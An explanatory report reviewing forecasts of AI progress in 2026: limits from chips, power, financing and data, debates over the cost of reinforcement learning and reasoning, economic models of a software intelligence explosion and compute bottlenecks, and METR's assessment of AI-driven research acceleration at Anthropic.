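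The estimates vary so widely that a shortage is hard to date. If the highest supply figure and the lowest demand figure are right, demand would take a little over four years to catch up with supply, and longer if we count the older chips that make up most of the world's compute. With the lowest supply figure and the highest demand figure, demand had already overtaken supply. The earlier date is more consistent with prices, since the hourly cost of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

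Better-suited hardware can make up part of the difference. In November Epoch AI reported that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold, because new chips are better at moving data as well as calculating. Shipments of Google's own chips, an alternative to Nvidia's, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, measured by compute. If demand still outruns supply, the researchers expect the best models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones. Small models are improving quickly, so those users would not necessarily get worse AI than before.

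### Power

OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of electrical capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. The company internally forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW by the end of that year, capacity growth would slow from threefold to 2.5-fold a year.

In January 2026 the world's AI chips needed over 10 GW of power, about twice as much as New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). OpenAI's compute has grown fourfold a year while its power capacity tripled, so it gets about a third more compute from each watt every year. If the rest of the world improves at that rate and total compute keeps tripling, AI's demand for power will grow about 2.25-fold a year and pass 100 GW around the start of 2029. This projection extends two short trends, but it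 roughly indicates how much new generation and transmission the present pace would require.

Very large single sites are harder to supply. In April 2025 Epoch AI projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 GW of power. According to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, Epoch AI thought companies would probably find the chips and the capital but might not find enough power.

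How soon a data centre can get power matters much more than the price of electricity. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Its owner would lose less by paying three times the normal price for electricity than by leaving the data centre idle.

Developers can also spread their power demand across many sites. Epoch AI estimated that training, experiments and serving customers each took roughly a third of AI's power. A company can serve customers from smaller, scattered sites, which leaves more of the power at its largest sites for training.

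### Money

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that hyperscalers would spend $770 billion on capital investments in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. In June, Epoch AI calculated that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to draw down savings, borrow, or find outside investors, so their plans would depend more on whether lenders and investors expect AI to be profitable.

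So far, revenue growth has given investors reason to keep investing. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, calculated that revenue at the leading developers, excluding Google, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8x in early 2026 (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, 2026).

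Todd later put Anthropic's September run rate at around $65 billion, although press reports of a figure that high relied on an unnamed source. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, or close to $40 billion a year. If both numbers are right, its sales more than cover its compute bill, though it has other costs. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Epoch AI used Anthropic as a case study and judged that financing was unlikely to be the first thing to stop compute from growing.

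OpenAI describes a cycle in which more compute leads to better models, better models bring in revenue, and revenue pays for more compute. Its charts show compute and revenue both tripling each year. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher known for his work on existential risk, doubts this account. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he pointed out that a developer has to double its training compute about 20 times to halve a model's error at predicting text. With returns that weak, it would be a remarkable coincidence if tripling compute always tripled revenue. He thinks it more likely that revenue determines how much compute OpenAI can afford. If he is right, buying more chips will not by itself produce the sales to pay for them, and a lull in sales would quickly slow the growth of compute.

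The LessWrong essay *Slowdown After 2028* argues that by about 2029, funding can no longer grow at its present pace unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. Such success now seems more likely than it once did. Even *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would earn only $38 billion a year in September 2026, well below Todd's figure for Anthropic.

### Data

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, a stage called pre-training. People write new text much more slowly than developers expand their training runs, so the supply of good text will eventually fall behind. *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that natural text will run out at around the same time as the money. Ord also expects pre-training to receive a smaller share of compute as high-quality text becomes scarce.

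He goes further in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, writing that pre-training growth had already stalled. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review that over 100 experts helped to produce, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) agree that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after pre-training, but say that more compute for pre-training still makes models better.

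Text written by AI is one substitute for human text. In a technique called distillation, a developer has its best model solve problems step by step, then trains a smaller model to imitate the solutions. This has made good models much cheaper to run, but the smaller models seem more brittle and may look better on benchmarks than they are. Distillation also mostly spreads existing abilities to cheaper models rather than creating new ones.

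The other substitute is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts a problem many times and a program rewards the attempts that reach the right answer. RL needs checkable answers but doesn't need human-written solutions, and Ord notes that it has allowed other AI systems to surpass human ability, which imitation does not. But it is extremely slow, and he calculates that a model receives less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute from RL as from predicting text. RL works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, so he thinks recent benchmark gains are weaker evidence of progress on other tasks than earlier gains were.

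Reinforcement learning eases the shortage of data by using more compute, but Ord and Epoch AI disagree about whether developers can afford the extra compute.

### Ord and Epoch AI on the cost of reasoning

Reinforcement learning (RL) teaches models to reason at length before they answer. Developers can improve such a model by giving it more RL during training or by letting it reason for longer each time someone uses it (inference scaling). Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that RL training will soon be too expensive to increase much further, leaving developers dependent on inference scaling.

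His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, showing scores on a mathematics competition. Multiplying the reasoning compute by 100 raised the score from about 20% to 80%. Multiplying the RL compute by 100 raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Scores rise by a roughly constant amount each time compute grows tenfold, so if RL adds half as much per tenfold increase, it needs four increases (10,000 times the compute) to match what longer reasoning achieves with two (100 times).

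The exact number depends heavily on how one reads the charts. Using those rounded scores without rounding the slope to a half gives about 4,300 instead of 10,000. Ord checked his estimate against a later chart for OpenAI's o3 model, in which four tenfold steps took the score from 26% to 88%. The same calculation there gives about 7,400. All three figures support his main point that RL is the route that needs much more compute.

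At first, though, developers could scale up RL with little extra compute, because they had started with so little of it. Ord illustrates this with o3, which used about ten times as much RL as o1. If that raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the amount used for pre-training alone, the model improved noticeably for little extra compute. By July 2025 xAI seemed to be using as much compute for RL as for pre-training. From there, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord expected one or two more jumps in reasoning ability, after which RL would no longer bring gains for so little extra compute.

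Another drawback of longer reasoning is that the developer pays for it every time someone uses the model. A company can spread the cost of training over millions of customers, but not the cost of each answer. In December 2025 Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, used a METR chart to estimate what AI agents cost for work that would take a person an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take people 45 minutes and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, about what a human software engineer costs. Ord called his evidence moderate. It covered few models, and some of the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates that may have been several times too high.

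Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this, including that much of the benefit of RL comes from letting models reason for longer, but argues that the price of any given ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025 a model needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. By December a newer model needed about 5 million, at a third of the total cost. At the tenfold rate, a task that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

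Epoch AI also considers the evidence on RL too thin to support the 10,000x figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis of its best-known charts, and developers have probably improved their methods since. In one study at a much smaller scale, a better RL method more than doubled the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. Doubling the gain here would cut the four tenfold increases to two, so RL would need 100 times as much compute instead of 10,000 times.

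Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* offers a third view. Longer tasks also cost more when people do them, so rising AI costs are a problem only if they rise as a fraction of the human cost. The essay suggests that most progress in 2025 probably did not depend on such a rise, but its charts illustrate the idea with invented data. Ord's hourly rates already adjust for task length, and they still rose, though the evidence for this is weak.

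Epoch AI's reply is convincing about existing abilities but less so about new ones, since each may cost more than the last when it first appears, even if all of them get cheaper later. Ord wrote that customers would have to wait for prices to fall. If prices fall by a factor of five to ten each year, an agent that costs ten times as much as a person would become competitive in 12 to 17 months. That wait would delay adoption, but it would be a more serious obstacle for a company that wanted to run thousands of its newest agents as researchers immediately.

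Events in 2026 did not settle the matter. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) reported that pre-training, RL, longer reasoning and better software for agents were all still producing gains. But Ord had expected only a little slowing that year and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He thought adding compute would be about half as important to AI progress as before, though a new way of using compute might restore its importance. He also warned that METR's time horizons could keep rising even if he was right, because METR measures what a model can do with little regard to cost.

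### Where the two camps stand

Disagreement about inputs does not follow the divide between catastrophe forecasters and benefit forecasters. Ord, for example, worries about existential risk but expects scaling to weaken. Members of both camps also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*. Kapoor was one of its writers, Narayanan was a senior adviser, and Lifland was an informal reviewer. In the report, Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that by 2030 progress will slow because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically. That range is wide enough to include both camps, though the report does not claim to represent each contributor's views.

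The camps disagree more about how much a shortage would matter than about whether one will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to affect society slowly even if it improves rapidly, so plentiful chips would not refute them. A shortage in 2029 would come too late to test the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027.

The limits matter most to people whose forecast dates fall between those two positions, such as Erdil, whose median is 2040. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that if AI has not transformed the economy by about 2029, developers will need until around 2050 to repeat this decade's growth in pre-training compute. If that is right, anyone who thinks progress depends mainly on compute should expect more progress before 2030 than in the decade after, and a lower chance of a breakthrough in each later year.

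Even then, Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to hit a "wall" in 2029, because steady spending would keep adding chips for years, the chips would keep improving, and companies could still develop new models with the compute they had. Kokotajlo's forecast of an intelligence explosion depends on the last of these.

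## Can AI speed up AI research without much more computing power?

A developer that cannot get more chips can still improve its software, which here means a model's design, its training methods and data, and the programs that help it use tools. In the software-only singularity that Erdil described, AI would do this work itself and keep getting better at it. Critics think good ideas will become scarce too quickly for this to happen, or that AI researchers will have plenty of ideas but too few chips to test them.

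### How the feedback loop works

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson describe the loop in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Forethought is a research group that studies how the world might prepare for very advanced AI. The two authors suppose that AI can do every part of software research, and that developers get no more chips from then on. The loop then has four steps:

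1. AI researchers running on the developer's chips find a better algorithm.
2. The algorithm lets the same chips run more copies of the AI, or more capable ones.
3. This larger or better workforce does more research each month.
4. Its research leads to the next improvement, and the cycle repeats.

Each improvement also uses up one of the easier ideas, so the next one takes more work. Progress accelerates only if the research workforce grows faster than the amount of work each new improvement requires.

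Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a single AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AIs. The pace of progress after that depends on how many papers each later doubling takes.

| | Papers needed for each doubling | AIs at work | Months each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress fizzles out | 2, 6, 18 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
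| Progress explodes | 2, 3, 4.5 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in both rows. In the second row, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take only eight months in total. Physical limits would stop real progress before it became infinite, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

Economists use a general version of this model for technological progress:

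growth rate of A = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of the software, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when research effort increases. It falls below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

When AI does all the research on fixed chips, R grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises as the software improves only if λ is larger than β. Researchers write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β. Roughly, r is the number of times software doubles when total research to date doubles.

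Progress could still be fast if r is below 1. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but the software still becomes about 30 times better in under a year. Eth and Davidson think the leading systems now gain very roughly that much in a year from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. If r is 3 instead, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and the fifth takes less than five days. Both examples ignore duplicated work.

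They chose a month because they expect full automation to speed up research immediately. They estimate that software efficiency now doubles about every six months, and guess that this could fall to a month or two. The chips that train a leading model can later run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, far more than the number of top human researchers. But the first automated researchers may be very inefficient. If one needs thousands of seconds of computation to match a second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

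### Estimates of r

Human researchers have improved software for decades, so forecasters can estimate r before AI takes over the work. When software improves at a steady rate, the growth in research effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and r equals the rate of software improvement divided by the growth rate of research effort.

Eth and Davidson collected these estimates, all but the last from Epoch AI:

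| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (5th to 95th percentile: 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of data needed) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 3.5 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

They calculated the last row by dividing the median improvement in algorithms, 28% a year, by the growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, about 7% a year. They say readers should be especially skeptical of this figure.

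The table has no row for language models, the technology most likely to do the research. According to preliminary internal work at Epoch AI, r is at least as high for them as for image recognition. Eth and Davidson then up to double the figures because techniques such as fine-tuning add to the gains from better training. They perhaps double them again because software also gives AI new abilities that efficiency measures don't capture. Their best guess for r is therefore between 1 and 4.

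The data have weaknesses. Most of the estimates measure research effort by counting researchers, although their quality may have changed. The image recognition estimate concerns the computing power needed to train a system, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the computing power needed to run one. r must eventually fall, because software on a fixed set of chips cannot improve forever. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect that limit to be just above human ability, since humans are probably only the first species clever enough to do science, not the cleverest possible.

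The most serious weakness of these estimates is that computers improved enormously over the same years. Faster machines let researchers run more and larger experiments, which may account for some of the progress that the estimates attribute to the researchers themselves. Eth and Davidson therefore lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2 if the supply of chips stays the same. That range is centered on 1 in proportional terms, so we can't tell from the data whether the loop would speed up or fade. They still consider an explosion on fixed hardware "at least decently likely".

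### The compute objection

AI research is largely experimental. A researcher who thinks of a new training method usually has to train a model with it to find out whether it works. A million AI systems doing research and sharing today's chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Economists describe such trade-offs with a formula called the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

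R = [αL^ρ + (1−α)K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

L is research labour, including the labour of AI, and K is the compute available for experiments. The weight α (alpha) sets the relative importance of labour, and ρ (rho) measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. If ρ is negative, labour and compute are complements, like cooks and ovens in a kitchen where every dish has to be baked. Adding cooks increases the kitchen's output only until the ovens are full.

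If α is 0.5 and L and K both start at 1, R also starts at 1. If L then grows without limit while K stays the same, and ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and R approaches 0.5^(1/ρ). Research effort can therefore never exceed 2 times its starting level if ρ is −1, 4 times if ρ is −0.5, or 32 times if ρ is −0.2.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
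| −1 | 1.8x | 2x | 2x | 2x |
| −0.5 | 2.3x | 3.8x | 4x | 4x |
| −0.2 | 2.8x | 10x | 20x | 32x |
| −0.1 | 3x | 18x | 66x | 1,024x |
| 0 | 3.2x | 32x | 316x | none |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how a limit on research effort affects the feedback loop. If ρ is negative, progress can run away only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They think this is implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI. If ρ is zero, research effort has no limit, but labour is only part of what research needs, so with α at 0.5 the loop accelerates only if r is above 2. If ρ is positive, the original condition of r above 1 applies.

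In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson calls compute bottlenecks the best objection to his view. He quotes a version of the objection from Epoch AI, which took its value for the substitution parameter ρ from a study of American manufacturing. That value, about −0.4, would limit AI software progress to about six times its present pace. Davidson has heard that economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the limit between about 2 and 100 times the present pace.

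A small change in ρ, from −0.2 to −0.1, raises the limit from 32 to 1,024, and published estimates of ρ differ by much more than that. The economic studies also cover conditions quite unlike an automated laboratory. In many of them, the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas AI might multiply research labour by thousands. Nobody has data on how research would go with a thousand times as many researchers and no more equipment, so both sides have to extrapolate.

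### Forethought's replies

Davidson thinks ρ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. One of his reasons is that researchers need experiments rather than compute itself, and each experiment needs less compute as algorithms improve. When an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Researchers can also learn about large models from small ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

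A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter, and that better algorithms don't let researchers run more of them. Davidson replies that training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute over the past ten years, so the world has been able to run fewer and fewer such experiments. If these experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed.

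His point about the past decade is a good one, but there is evidence that scale matters. In a 2025 study, Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms for pre-training improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Some of the best discoveries may therefore be useful only to people with a lot of compute, and small experiments might miss them. The difference could also arise because developers were looking for improvements to large models.

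Davidson also expects AI systems to choose experiments much better than human researchers do. They could find bugs before a run starts, stop it once the result is clear, and analyse every result in depth. He cites a survey in which Lifland and Kokotajlo asked eight AI researchers how much faster research would go if everyone in the field were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. The median answer was six times faster. Economic estimates of ρ capture the effect of more workers but not of better ones. The survey suggests that talent matters a great deal, but the answers are eight guesses about a situation that nobody has experienced.

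Davidson also talked to AI researchers about what they could do with practically unlimited intellectual labour. These conversations helped persuade him that a limit below ten times the present pace is implausible, and that a limit below 30 times is rather implausible. He gets his range for ρ largely by working backwards from these judgements. A sceptic who finds a low limit believable therefore has no reason to accept the range, and Davidson says this response is worth exploring.

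Some research needs little compute, such as work on better prompts and on better programs for helping a model use tools. One such route is enough if it leads to much more capable AI, even if the others stay blocked. Estimates of ρ are also closer to zero when measured over long periods, because firms reorganise to use whatever has become plentiful. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

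Training time is a separate problem because developers may spend months training a leading model. If each round of AI improving AI takes months, progress cannot accelerate very far. Eth and Davidson answer that developers can use some of their efficiency gains to train models faster. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, a developer could finish a run in a third of the time and still use the equivalent of ten times as much compute.

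In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord shows that AI progress cannot approach infinity in a finite time unless the time needed for each round of AI improving AI rapidly approaches zero. Training runs would therefore have to keep getting shorter. He also describes a milder possibility, in which growth is faster than exponential but progress always stays finite. This might happen if each round has some unavoidable delay, and it would still alarm anyone who has to regulate AI.

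Davidson tentatively estimates a 10–40% chance that software alone will produce an explosion despite the compute bottleneck. He defines an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase, within a year, in effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. This is a cautious estimate for the loop's best-known advocate. In the later *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), he and Thomas Houlden imagine AI researchers that think 120 times as fast as humans. They call their model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and don't put much faith in its specific numbers.

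If the software loop is too weak by itself, AI could still speed up its own development by designing better chips and then helping to manufacture them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* argues that software and chip design together are more likely than not to produce acceleration, and that adding chip production makes it very likely eventually. These wider loops take longer because manufacturing chips takes time.

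### What company data show about ρ

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily compute can replace researchers, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years. If replacing researchers with compute is easy, the companies should have bought far more compute per employee as a result.

They report σ (sigma), the percentage by which compute per researcher rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. Since σ equals 1/(1−ρ), labour and compute are substitutes when σ is above 1 (ρ is positive) and complements when it is below 1.

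Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 (a ρ of about 0.6) when they used total research compute, which would mean that compute does not limit the loop at all. When they instead counted experiments at close to the largest scale, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The results conflict because compute got cheaper while the largest models grew so fast that each experiment near their size became more expensive.

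The data do not show which of the two versions is correct. They consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and some of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. As a result, the number of large experiments never changes in their data, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason. The one-third figure came from press reports about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to the final training runs of its models, and the rest to experiments and other work.

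AI companies could produce better evidence by giving randomly chosen teams more staff or more compute and comparing the results, although this would be expensive. They could also ask managers how much faster their teams would work with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling both helps far more than doubling either alone, researchers and compute are strong complements.

### How strong was the loop in 2026?

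In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), led by Tom Cunningham of METR, estimated the loop's strength while people were still doing much of the research. They asked when progress would keep accelerating without growth in human staff, chips or other outside inputs. They point out that fully automating research would not guarantee this, because an automated laboratory can also run out of good ideas.

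They measure AI capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The loop sustains itself if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

- **The return to research**, which is the same as r. The team puts it at about 1, because they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year.
- **The effect of better algorithms on capability.** The index rises by about 6.5 points each time efficiency grows 2.7-fold.
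- **The effect of capability on research effort.** There is almost no direct evidence about this.

Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is roughly 1, each extra point on the index would have to increase research effort by at least 15%. If algorithms become three times as efficient, capability rises by about seven points. A 15% gain for each point then roughly triples research effort, which is just enough to keep up with the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

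To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models had improved by 16 points since early 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, tripling efficiency would less than double research effort. They also think the fourfold figure is probably too high. They conclude that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration, though the loop seemed to be getting stronger.

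This conclusion could easily change with different inputs. The 9% is an average, and AI has probably become more useful to researchers with each generation. If productivity doubled twice over those 16 points, and the second doubling came in the last four, the recent gain was about 17% a point, which is above the threshold. The return to research is also uncertain. The team's estimate uses 2024 data on pre-training, but a newer estimate that covers all of a model's development finds that algorithms improve tenfold a year. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and even the 9% average would exceed it. Research effort may well have grown faster too, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months.

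Two of the authors describe the calculation as "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026). They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

A burst of progress might also be short. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI made that process free, efficiency would at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, as in mathematics or in making existing models run faster. AI might therefore improve faster at these tasks but at its usual pace on work that is harder to judge.

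They also cite a METR study from August 2025 in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that growth in effective compute would accelerate threefold by 2029. The median was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. Specialists and superforecasters usually differ much more about the chance of extinction.

### The argument from diminishing returns

Naam (2026) went further than Cunningham's team, arguing in September in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He thinks each advance in AI speeds up research by less than the one before, and that maintaining the current pace takes exponentially more money and compute. He expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, but sees no sign that it is accelerating. He also relied on OpenAI's data about which research tasks its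 systems can do.

His estimate makes the loop look much weaker than the comparison between 9% and 15% does, although he cites the same economic model. A lower figure for AI's usefulness can account for most of the difference. For example, METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times, rather than 4 times. Over the same 16 points, that is only 2–4% a point, which would leave the loop about 3.5 to 7 times too weak.

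The best reply to Naam is that people still did much of the research when companies collected these figures, so the tasks that AI could not yet do were holding up the rest. The benefit of further improvements in AI could jump once it can do those tasks too. METR's November report on Anthropic also challenges Naam's observation that progress was not accelerating. METR found an acceleration that began in late 2025 and guessed that AI was responsible for most of it, but relied partly on data that outsiders cannot check.

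Naam later argued that large groups of AI agents working together are less effective than many people believe. In the growth model, this means a low λ. If he is right, r is also lower, and a million copies of an AI researcher would add much less than a million times what one copy adds.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas make a related case, which Noah Smith summarises in his newsletter Noahpinion. They show that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress requires more research spending than the last. They use an economic model of self-improving AI to conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

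Eth and Davidson agree that ideas get harder to find. In their example of an explosion, every doubling takes 50% more papers than the one before. This counts against an explosion only if the work needed for progress grows faster than the research workforce. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) similarly notes that progress can speed up in calendar time even while each improvement takes more work. Writing, printing and digital networks all helped progress by letting more people build on earlier results. Spending by human laboratories is also a poor guide to costs after automation, when better software would make research labour itself cheaper.

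Teresa Fort and colleagues studied more than four decades of data on American firms and questioned whether ideas are getting harder to find in the economy as a whole, according to EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*. They looked separately at whether research produces ideas and whether ideas make firms grow, since growth could slow even if research were as productive as ever. Their work weakens a general reason for expecting diminishing returns, but it doesn't measure r for AI software.

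Smith doubts that the answer matters much. He expects steady progress to make AI superhuman in most fields within relatively few years, even without an explosion. Forecasters who think society needs time to prepare have more reason to care, because an explosion could compress those years into months.

### Is AI research like mathematics?

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Kokotajlo and Erdil, thinks AI will soon be as good at AI research as it has become at mathematics. In passages Noahpinion quotes, he recalls that AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but credits a recent system with solving, in 88 hours, one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous open questions in mathematics. He argues that in both fields a researcher can get far by being extremely persistent and connecting ideas from neighbouring areas. Both fields also have answers that a program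 can check, so developers can give AI thousands of rounds of practice.

This is a good reason to doubt forecasts based on what AI researchers could do a year ago. If the comparison holds, AI could suddenly go from helping with research to doing all of it, and Naam's figures would soon be out of date.

However, the two fields differ in how much computing power it takes to check an answer. Verifying a formal proof takes little, but testing a new way to train a large model may require training one. Patel's argument therefore works best for research that needs only small or quick experiments. For other research, it depends on Davidson's claim that AI can learn what it needs from experiments that use less computing power.

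Patel also calculates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human, because it would work ten times as fast and never stop. In the CES formula with α at 0.5, 50 times the labour and no extra compute would multiply research effort by about two if ρ is −1, five if ρ is −0.2, and seven if ρ is 0. Patel expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times more reinforcement learning environments than developers have now, but developers would still need chips to train models in them.

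## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

By October 2026, AI had probably come close to doubling the pace at which Anthropic improves its models on well-specified tasks. METR made this estimate after reviewing a large amount of the company's internal data. Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence, and the acceleration appears much smaller in OpenAI's figures for its own models.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

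Anthropic invited METR to study its research from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Mother Jones reports that four METR researchers took part. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. The researchers wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of the change was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop further acceleration.

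Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of what Anthropic let it see, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, the compute used for training, staff numbers, the amount of code people wrote, and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff, though the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics. The two Anthropic researchers who knew most about measuring acceleration met frequently with METR's team. Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information it considered too sensitive.

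### A doubling on Anthropic's own index

METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AECI includes internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with those of the public index.

METR estimates that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After also considering other evidence, most of the METR staff on the project think Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

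Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in the system card (the technical document released with a model) for Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The unreleased models make it harder to believe that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then continued at its old pace, a view that Mowshowitz says was reasonable for someone who saw only the released models.

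The result also depends on how the analyst draws the trend. In April, Anthropic analysed its scores and found a 1.86-fold acceleration if the new trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28-fold if it began one model later, with Opus 4.6. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR had more models, but its estimate still ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks.

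METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other developers. This may be because Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow or its earlier scores were too low, either of which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look like an acceleration. METR lists an unusually slow start among the reasons it might be overestimating. It also warns that the index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check. A model could improve twice as fast at these tasks while improving much less at work that is hard to grade.

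METR might be underestimating too. Some growth rates seem to have increased again recently, and the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' effects on real work.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

Models improve partly because developers train them with more compute every year, which would happen without any help from AI. METR therefore had to check whether faster growth in Anthropic's training compute had caused the acceleration. It had the company's figures for training compute in many areas of research, and it is confident that this was not the cause. Compute still contributes to progress, but something else must explain the acceleration.

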